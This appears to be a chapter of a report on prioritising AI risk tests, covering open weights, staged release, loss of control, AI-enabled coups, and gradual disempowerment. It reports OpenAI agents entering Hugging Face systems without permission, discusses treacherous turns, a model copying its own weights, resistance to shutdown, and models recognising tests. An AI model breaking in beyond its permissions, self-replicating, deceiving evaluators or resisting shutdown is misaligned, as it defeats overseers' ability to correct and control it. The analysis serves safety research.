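Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known defence of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other technology. If a library book already explains how to pick a lock, a model that explains it equally well adds almost nothing. They found that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of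 open models for most kinds of misuse.

The principle is sound, and the formula for ranking harms already includes it, since *p* is the probability that releasing the model causes the harm. But the 2024 findings were about much weaker models, and the later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's study found only a small marginal risk from gpt-oss, while the attacks on Firefox show that an open model can now do cheaply what once took skilled work.

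Repeated comparisons with the previous model can also hide a large change. Suppose ten companies publish models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the previous one. Each company can truthfully describe its contribution as small, but together they raise the chance by about 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well. OpenAI's question about the High level covers absolute risk because its limit stays the same whatever other companies publish.

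DeepSeek's lowest tier has no such limit. If a reckless company published a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish any model slightly weaker than that one. The extra harm might be small because attackers could already use the stronger model, but the new model could still add some harm if it were cheaper to run or easier to modify.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions make it harder for two companies to lower their standards in response to each other, but OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.

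### Benefits that last as well

Open weights have lasting benefits too. Suppose a rural clinic checks an open model against 5,000 of its own X-rays. It can then use that version for ten years without sending patients' data to anyone. If the model were hosted, the provider could change or withdraw it. Open weights also let researchers repeat an old experiment on the same model and examine its internal workings. AISI relies on them for some of its safety research.

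Released weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July 2026 attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and CBS News reports that they urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The Next Web quotes a critic who replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and the balance probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what a model finds. The same open model may help a software company with automatic updates and put a hospital with 15-year-old equipment at risk.

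The benefits of a release can last as well as the harms, so permanence alone isn't a reason against it. If the developer expects to learn more, waiting has the quasi-option value described earlier because it keeps the choice open. But the clinic goes without the model in the meantime.

Old weights can remain dangerous after most users have moved to better models, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. If a 2026 model could help somebody make a pathogen, it could give the same help in 2036. Its marginal risk may have fallen by then, but possibly only because newer open models give even more help. Some other risks can fade with time, since an old model can't exploit a software flaw that everyone has repaired.

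### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages, an early attempt to keep the option of stopping a release partway. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the model to produce misleading or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI couldn't take back the versions it had already published, and its control over the rest depended on nobody else building the same model. In August two other researchers published their own full-size copy of GPT-2.

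Developers can now vary access as well as size. A company might host a model for six months, give the weights to a few vetted laboratories for another six, and only then publish them. Under its policy, DeepSeek should consider a staged release for its middle-tier models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish open models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law.

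Hosting a model before releasing its weights can reveal how people try to misuse it while the developer can still stop them. It will reveal less about attackers who wait for the weights so they can run the model unobserved on their own computers.

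## Loss of control and entrenched power

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, but hospitals can still update their equipment and governments can still pass laws. A few possible harms from AI would prevent even these responses. An AI system might stop anyone from shutting it down, or a small group might use AI to take over a government and stay in power. Either event would leave people unable to correct mistakes, including mistakes unrelated to AI.

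### The argument from losing the means of correction

The argument for testing for these harms first has three premises.

1. People can correct an AI system only while somebody can understand what is going wrong and can stop or replace the system.
2. Some AI systems, or people who use them, might take that ability away.
3. After that, people can't act on anything they learn from the mistake.

Therefore the evidence that leads to a correction has to come before people lose the ability to make one.

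Suppose an AI system runs the cranes at a port and starts stacking containers too high. If the engineers can overrule it, a few stacks fall and they correct the fault that week. If the system rejects their commands and runs on computers they can't reach, stacks keep falling even though the engineers know what is wrong.

If a fault does damage *h* each year, and people have a probability *c* of correcting it in any year, then on average it lasts 1/*c* years and does *h*/*c* of damage in total. A fault that costs $3 million a year therefore costs $6 million in total when *c* is 0.5 and $300 million when *c* is 0.01. Anything that lowers *c* also increases the total damage from every later fault in the same system. An epidemic is different because the survivors can still develop a vaccine and write stricter rules for the next model, even though the deaths are irreversible.

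### What counts as loss of control, and how likely it is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A government that had to shut every data centre in the country for a month would face enormous costs, but it could then make new rules. If regaining control is impossible, no budget is large enough, and the measure *s*(*T*, *C*) is 0 for every period and cost.

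*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. OpenAI arguably lost control in this sense when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but not in the stricter sense, because its staff shut the tests down. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may be using different definitions.

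Experts disagree widely about how likely the stricter kind is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report gives no probability of its own, but it identifies three conditions for loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A model that answers questions about parcel deliveries has far fewer opportunities than the same model running a cloud computing platform. A developer can therefore lower the probability *p* by limiting a model's access, without changing the model.

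The review concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents still failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. However, the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such findings soon become outdated. Five months after the review, OpenAI's agents spent more than a week inside systems they had no permission to enter. The review's conclusion also covers only systems that actively undermine control, not the slower process of people handing more and more decisions to AI.

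### Why OpenAI tracks self-improvement but not replication

OpenAI once combined AI self-improvement and autonomous replication in a single category, Model Autonomy, but separated them in version 2 of its framework. It now tracks self-improvement because it considers a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities a "potentially irremediable" risk.

A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the Critical level, AI research is fully automated. One sign would be OpenAI keeping up, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example 4 weeks instead of 20.

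Suppose testers need six weeks to examine each generation of an AI system. If a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, they finish 14 weeks before the next one. If one arrives every 4 weeks, then at the end of a year they are still examining the ninth generation while the company is using the thirteenth. If each generation helped to build the next, a fault in the ninth may have affected the four that followed it.

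The company could still pause its research while the testers caught up. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Self-improvement is therefore irremediable only if nobody notices the acceleration in time, or if those who notice can't or won't stop it. This is a good reason to measure self-improvement early, but it also means that self-improvement is only potentially irremediable.

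Autonomous replication would probably be harder to remedy, because copies of a model could be running on computers nobody has identified. It remains a Research Category, however, because its threat models are immature. OpenAI also defines it narrowly, as severe harm that a model causes without using any tracked capability. A model that broke into servers to copy itself would fall under cybersecurity, while one that paid for servers with money from investment scams might count as replication.

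The evidence on replication is weak, as OpenAI suggests. Uuk and colleagues found two suitable studies, which had conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new server. But in other tests, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

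### How AI could make a seizure of power last

Most rulers depend on the cooperation of many people. Suppose a president loses an election and orders 20,000 soldiers to occupy the capital. If 8,000 stay in their barracks, the president may not be able to hold the city. Tax officials and power station workers can also refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all these jobs and reliably followed the president's orders, these refusals would matter much less.

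Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They point out that many governments fell because soldiers or other essential supporters joined a coup or chose not to stop one. A regime that used loyal AI systems for its essential work would not face this danger. If it was powerful enough, it could also put down a revolt by the rest of the population.

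They consider three other reasons why states have been unstable, and how AGI might remove them.

| Source of change | Historical example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years; the Aztec empire lasted about a century | World government, or dominance over all rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | AI systems that preserve the founders' aims |
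| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any rival to overcome |
| Coup or revolution | Armies joined rebels or stood aside | AI systems in place of soldiers and officials |

It is uncertain how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

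The formula 1/*c* gives a rough idea of how much longer AI could keep a regime in power. Suppose a dictatorship has a 3 per cent chance each year of falling to a coup or revolution, a 1 per cent chance of collapsing when a leader dies, and a 1 per cent chance of losing a war. It would last about 20 years on average. Replacing its soldiers and officials with loyal AI would remove the 3 per cent risk and extend the average to 50 years. Solving succession as well would extend it to 100. Only a regime with no serious foreign rivals could last much longer than that.

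Close surveillance would also make revolt harder, although it is still expensive. At the 2022 prices that Finnveden and colleagues use, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that rate, watching every resident of a country of 10 million people around the clock would have cost about $876 billion a year. A hundredfold fall in prices would reduce that to about $9 billion. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would need far less surveillance than this.

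Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be technically feasible for an institution with worldwide dominance to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that this is likely, and their argument assumes people have learned how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody yet knows how to do. They are less sure about keeping those goals stable than about storing them or defending the institution. Another supporter of the idea, writing in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

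A dictatorship that lasted 50 years instead of 20 would already be irreversible for most of the people living under it, so testers don't need to settle what could happen over a million years. But the historical comparison also shows why a coup in one country might not last. Other countries could impose sanctions or invade, and if the regime rented its AI from a foreign company, that company could switch it off. None of these responses is certain to work, and the company couldn't cut off a regime that had its own copy of the weights.

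In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. An online commenter on their work argues that an attempted coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with their makers' intentions, to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If this is right, the soldiers in the earlier example are a check on the AI systems as well as on the president.

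A test before release could show whether a model would help somebody plan a coup or carry out plainly illegal orders, but not who will command the model after a government installs it in an army. Evidence about that has to come from contracts, military rules and the way the government divides control, so testing is only part of the necessary precaution.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about the premises

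The incidents involving OpenAI's agents happened quickly, but they did not take away anyone's ability to correct what went wrong. OpenAI could still shut down its agents, and the Australian government could still repair the Medicare portal.

Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that grades loss of control by the severity of the harm and how hard it is to interrupt. An event that is low on both is a "deviation", one that does severe harm but is easy to interrupt is "bounded", and one that is high on both is "strict". The attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation, or bounded at most, so it isn't an example of people permanently losing control. It is still good evidence that agents can act faster than their developer notices.

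The attack also complicates the argument's conclusion, because OpenAI learned from it and now monitors its tests in real time. Useful evidence can therefore come from a small failure as well as from a planned test. If small failures reliably came before large ones, developers could learn much of what they needed from systems already in use. But Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different ones only when it is deployed and capable enough. A long record of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring after deployment necessary but not sufficient, because people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them.

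### Whether anyone can test for loss of control

If evidence is required beforehand, someone must be able to produce it. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three team members independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

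They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Deception had the most support, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns that artificial prompts had encouraged. No study did well on whether its results would apply in real use. The team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet the chosen studies still gave only weak support. But the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents of 2026.

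Better experiments may not fully solve the problem. The most realistic way to find out whether a model could survive on the open internet would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues accept that strong evidence of this kind may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties. They see this as a limit on research, not as a sign that models lack the capability.

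Even a property that researchers can study safely may be hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, such as recognizing that they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues find that the evidence leans slightly against situational awareness, because a model may have memorized facts about itself instead of working them out. Stricter scoring changes their rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". The disagreement matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

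*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests a partial answer: tracking "precursor" capabilities such as replication and resistance to shutdown. Researchers can study these in closed environments and break them into smaller steps. For example, if replication requires four independent steps, and a model succeeds at them 90, 80, 30 and 95 per cent of the time, it completes all four about 21 per cent of the time. If the next model succeeds at the third step 90 per cent of the time, the total rises to about 62 per cent. That increase gives the developer a specific reason to add safeguards, even though no model has ever escaped.

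Such tests are better at ruling a danger out than at proving it exists. A model that can't do an essential step probably can't replicate by itself, if the testers have brought out its full ability and it can't work around the step. A model that passes every step may still fail when it has to combine them over several weeks in a changing environment, and passing doesn't show that it would try to replicate.

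### The objection that any catastrophe would qualify

A different worry is that this reasoning gives weight to any catastrophe someone can describe. Suppose a critic claims that a recipe app has a one-in-a-billion chance of somehow leading to a permanent dictatorship over 8 billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of eight people living under permanent tyranny, so this risk seems more urgent than a fault that will certainly give three users food poisoning. By counting future generations as well, the critic could raise the average until the app ranked first for testing.

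OpenAI's requirements that a risk be plausible and measurable exclude this claim, because the recipe app has no credible path to dictatorship and no test could reveal one. The formula *d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* gives a similar result. If no test could detect the danger, *d* is zero and testing prevents no loss, however large *L* is.

These replies don't settle how much attention loss of control should get. Experts who agree on a causal path might still put its probability at 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and a hundredfold difference in *p* can easily change which test comes first. Requiring good measurements also has a drawback, as the exclusion of autonomous replication shows. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers favour preventing unlikely disasters alongside work on current harms because such disasters would be irreversible, but that people disagree about how to balance the two.

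Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. They add that regulators shouldn't expect the same standard of evidence for every risk, because risks with complicated causes are harder to study. The two pieces of advice can conflict when a testing team has only a few days. Choosing tests that serve more than one purpose can reduce the conflict. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication also help to assess deliberate misuse, so the results would be useful even if the sceptics about loss of control were right.

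## How gradual harms become irreversible

A coup backed by AI, or an AI system that nobody could switch off, might within days take away people's ability to correct mistakes. People can also lose that ability over decades. The case for testing for fast and irreversible harms first assumes that developers will have time to notice slower harms and respond to them after release. Sometimes they will, but slow damage can become permanent, people can come to depend on its cause, and they can forget what things were like before.

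### Damage that passes a threshold

Suppose fertilizer from nearby farms washes into a lake. Each month adds 1 unit of damage, and 2 per cent of the existing damage heals. After *n* months the damage is

50 × (1 − 0.98^*n*).

The damage to the lake rises towards 50 units, where healing would cancel out the new damage. But suppose that at 30 units weeds choke the lake and it stops healing. The damage reaches that level after about 45 months.

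If surveys detect the damage after about 25 months, when it reaches 20 units, the council has 20 months left to act. If it needs 24 months to plan and build new drains, it finishes four months too late, even though the damage built up gradually. If it had finished in month 44, half of the damage would have healed within three years.

The damage grew by 1 unit in the first month, by 0.6 a month when the surveyors noticed it, and by 0.4 a month at the threshold. This slowdown may even have reassured the council, since anyone looking at a graph could reasonably have thought the problem was levelling off.

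A slow harm allows a partial response. If the farmers had halved their runoff as soon as the survey came out, the damage would have settled at 25 units, and the council could have taken as long as it liked over the drains.

### Dependence that makes withdrawal costly

The ambulance service in an earlier example couldn't safely switch off its AI dispatcher because it no longer had enough staff. This kind of dependence grows with time. Suppose a benefits office with 400 human assessors starts using AI to decide disability claims and stops hiring new assessors. Each year, a tenth of the remaining assessors leave. Each assessor can train one newcomer, which takes three years.

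After 7 years about 190 assessors are left, and a single round of training would almost restore the original number. After 20 years only 49 are left, and the office would need three rounds, which would take nine years. If the office then discovers a fault that the supplier can't fix, it has to keep using the faulty system or leave most claims undecided.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that people often get stuck with a technology more because of money already spent, established routines and the need to fit in with everyone else than because it is better. He gives the example of railways in the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. A company that wanted to change its track width would also have had to replace or convert its trains.

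### Losing the baseline

People may not notice a slow harm if they have nothing to compare the present with. Suppose examiners rescale a national writing test every five years so that the average score is always 100. If pupils' unaided writing gets 3 per cent worse in each five-year period, the average will still be 100 after 25 years, although their unaided writing will be about 14 per cent worse.

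The examiners could detect a decline in pupils' skills by giving today's pupils an old paper, provided that somebody had kept the paper and the original marks. They could also compare pupils who use AI with pupils who don't, but only until everyone uses it. Experiments could test whether AI weakens such skills. To learn this from experience after deployment, somebody has to measure the skills before the system comes into general use.

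### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described more generally why new technology is hard to control. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on his dilemma, explains that new technologies are still changing at first, and that their effects become clear only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life. By then other technologies and habits depend on them, so changing one technology requires changing many other things.

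For slow social harms, the dilemma weakens two premises of the argument for testing fast and irreversible harms first, because tests before release may not detect the harm and correcting it after release may cost too much.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, recommended spending less effort on predicting effects and more on keeping decisions reversible, correctable and flexible. In the benefits office, this might mean continuing to hire 40 assessors a year so that the office could switch the software off if it needed to, even though their salaries would look like a waste until then.

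### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Both products caused harm gradually.

In 1922 the scientist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about a lead additive for petrol. Companies began selling leaded petrol the next year, and in 1924 several workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning among the public would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before people noticed. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

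The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control such chemicals. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these chemicals high above the Antarctic peaked only around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole.

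| | Leaded petrol | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Main action | US reductions from the 1970s; last country stopped in 2021 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Recovery | Exposure fell, but harm to children's brains is lasting | Ozone back to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere |

The ozone dates come from a 2022 assessment and assume that governments keep their current policies. The next assessment is due to be submitted on 31 December 2026, according to NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. WMO (2025) attributes the small ozone hole of 2024 partly to natural variation, but also reports a long-term improvement. Ozone depletion is therefore a slow harm that people have partly repaired, though full recovery over the Antarctic is projected to come almost 80 years after the treaty and will not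 undo the skin cancers that people developed in the meantime.

Neither history fits Collingridge's dilemma exactly. Clark gave his warning before leaded petrol went on sale, so the problem was more a failure to act on a warning than the lack of one. CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years when Molina and Rowland published their work, yet governments still phased them out, helped by manufacturers who developed substitutes. The biggest difference is that the ozone layer can recover by itself after the pollution stops, while a child's damaged brain may not.

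### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Discussions of existential risk usually focus on a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and compares it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

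First, several AI systems each cause a local problem. These problems spread through connected parts of society, such as markets and governments, and make one another worse. As the problems build up, people become less able to correct them. Finally, a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust and disinformation hinder the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

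The final attack in this scenario is fast, but the slow harms matter because they reduce *r*, the share of the damage that people can prevent or repair. Suppose a blackout would do $200 billion of damage if nobody responded. A well-run country might prevent or repair 90 per cent of this and lose $20 billion. If years of distrust and instability reduced that share to 30 per cent, the same blackout would cost it $140 billion. A developer that assumes people will always cope with cyberattacks as well as they do today may therefore underestimate the damage. Leaving the slow harms for later can also make the fast ones worse.

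Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse might spread but not why it would be permanent. Connections can also help countries recover, since a country without power can import generators from one that still has it.

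### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route to catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
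2. AI gradually takes over that work, because each employer or government department has good reason to replace people with something better or cheaper.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and voting and buying have less effect as AI systems make more of the decisions.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that can ignore them has less reason to protect their income.
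5. People eventually have too little influence to reverse the process, although no AI system ever seized power.

Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI did most of the work and taxes on wages provided only 5 per cent of revenue, the same strike would hardly matter. The workers could still vote, but they would have lost one way to make the government listen.

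### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People also notice harm and resist it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Some of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. People may also change course before a disaster because they expect one.

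He seems right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a government may strengthen the existing order by putting down unrest. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

Institutions can adapt without a revolt, as regulators did for aviation and medicine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this but argues that institutions may improve and still fall behind. In the lake example, adaptation is like faster healing. If 4 per cent of the damage healed each month instead of 2, the damage would settle at 25 units, below the threshold. But if the farms also doubled their runoff, the damage would climb toward 50 units again and cross the threshold after only about 22 months.

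Some adaptations could backfire. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper, warns that a formal procedure for objecting to AI decisions can make an institution look legitimate enough to hand even more decisions to AI. For example, a benefits office might point to its appeals form to justify dismissing its last human assessors.

### Whether the chain of events is plausible

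*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, questions the economic steps in the argument. It argues that even if human work becomes worthless, people will still own companies and shares, so the income from AI will go to human owners, and governments can tax it. The writer finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted. The writer thinks extreme concentration of power among those people is more likely, and guesses that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their owners want is a tenth as likely as either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

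In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a respondent defending the paper gives the example of neighbouring states in an arms race. Even if each state has a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might fail to agree because each state fears that a complicated deal will leave it powerless. The respondent is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

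Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* examines takeover by AI, a different route to the same result. He finds only a speculative case that AI would gain the extreme power that radical disempowerment would require. The gradual version also depends on a long chain of events that nobody has observed. But even if the critics are right that power would become concentrated among a ruling group instead, that would be a lasting harm to nearly everyone outside it.

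The notes also suggest postponing work on gradual harms, because people will understand them better once they begin and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This common argument is reasonable while people can still measure the change and do without the technology. But understanding the problem won't help the benefits office if it has nobody left to assess claims.

### Thresholds that nobody has measured

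Both theories depend on a point of no return, and neither shows where it is. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical thresholds using past trends and regular monitoring, but leaves the thresholds' values to other work. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can't rebuild lost human skills by normal means, but leaves its location as an open research question.

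In the lake example, the time the council had left depended heavily on the unknown threshold. With a threshold of 22 units, the council would have had less than four months after the survey. With a threshold of 45, it would have had more than seven years, and with a threshold of 55, the damage would never have reached that level. Someone who knows only that damage is building up can't tell these cases apart.

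Ecologists can study lakes that have already failed, but there is no other world economy to compare with ours. Smaller tests are possible, such as a benefits office switching off its software for a week each year to see how many claims its staff can still decide.

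## Whether the rule neglects manipulation and structural erosion

Finding out where a slow harm becomes permanent takes years of measurement. The main objection to the rule is that a developer that tests for fast and irreversible harms first may never begin that measurement.

### The charge

The argument has four steps.

1. Testers who follow the rule look for harms that begin with a visible event, such as the release of a pathogen or a break-in at a power company.
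2. Manipulation, dependence on AI, loss of skill and erosion of public trust rarely begin that way. Each misleading conversation or skipped exercise does little damage, and most of it looks easy to correct.
3. Testers therefore put these harms last and run out of time before reaching them.
4. Nobody measures the harms after release either, so they build up unnoticed.

If somebody does measure them after release, the developer has postponed the work and the charge of neglect fails.

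Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It argues that the draft concentrated on remote dangers and barely covered the unintended harm that companies could do by deploying immature AI commercially on a huge scale. It predicts that work on the remote dangers would take resources away from risks with better evidence.

But the risks that Hugging Face says the draft neglects aren't all slow. One is a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, which would be sudden. Another is the combined effect of several biased systems on the same group of people, which could take years to show. Hugging Face's objection is that the draft overlooked ordinary failures, whatever their speed.

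### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the best-known example of a company dropping a risk of this kind. OpenAI justified this by saying that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that its framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm. It concluded that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria or mention speed.

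OpenAI didn't make persuasion a Research Category either. It relies instead on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, on investigations of influence operations, and on studies of how its models affect users' emotional well-being. OpenAI may still test persuasion a little, because one Research Category, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

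The first reason is only partly convincing. OpenAI's examples of societal solutions are technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from. These could help a voter who sees a faked video of a candidate, but they would do little for a man who knows he is talking to a chatbot that gradually persuades him to stop taking his medicine.

The second reason depends on OpenAI's high bar for severity, which counts only death, grave injury and economic damage. Suppose that on the night before an election, 3 million voters get a phone call in which a candidate's cloned voice announces that she has withdrawn. She loses, and the courts refuse to order a new vote. This harm is fast and has no remedy, so it easily meets the fifth criterion. But it isn't severe in OpenAI's sense, because nobody has died or been gravely injured and the result can't be given a price.

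### Which criterion excludes which harm

Three more invented cases help to separate the criteria:

- Over several years, 2 million lonely people come to rely on a chatbot for company and see less of their friends.
- Pharmacists who use AI to check prescriptions get worse at spotting dangerous doses. Over fifteen years, their mistakes kill 4,000 patients whenever the software is down.
- Criminals use a chatbot to talk savers into worthless investments. The losses reach $250 billion over five years, and the authorities can recover most of the money.

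| Harm | Severe as OpenAI defines it | Measurable before release | Fast or without a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked calls before an election | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on a chatbot for company | Probably not | Poorly | Probably not |
| Pharmacists' loss of skill | Yes | Poorly | Depends on the description |
| Savings lost to manipulation | Yes | Yes | No |

As described earlier, whether the harm can be remedied depends on which outcome is counted, and the pharmacists' case has this ambiguity. Retraining is a feasible remedy for the loss of skill, but there is no remedy for the patients' deaths.

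If OpenAI deleted the fifth criterion and changed nothing else, only the investment fraud would clearly join the list. The faked calls would still not be severe enough, the pharmacists' loss of skill would still be too hard to measure, and the reliance on chatbots would probably fail on both counts. Critics who blame the fifth criterion for all these omissions are therefore mostly wrong.

They have a better case against the criteria taken together. Damage that builds up over years in many small pieces is hard to add up, so its severity is hard to show. It is also hard to reproduce in a test. A slow harm is therefore likely to fail several criteria at once, and removing one of them would seldom be enough to get it tested.

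### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own. This is the point at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A spokesperson said the company had also developed new tests for manipulation, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

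A model reaches the manipulation level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework still calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only just begun.

Speed has a different role in Google DeepMind's framework than in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind says that the "lower velocity of harm" from manipulation, along with society's ability to defend itself, counts against expensive measures to stop thieves from copying the model. But it still includes manipulation among the capability levels it normally assesses a new frontier model against before the first release outside the company. Even the effect on security is small, since Google DeepMind recommends the same level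 of protection for manipulation as for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

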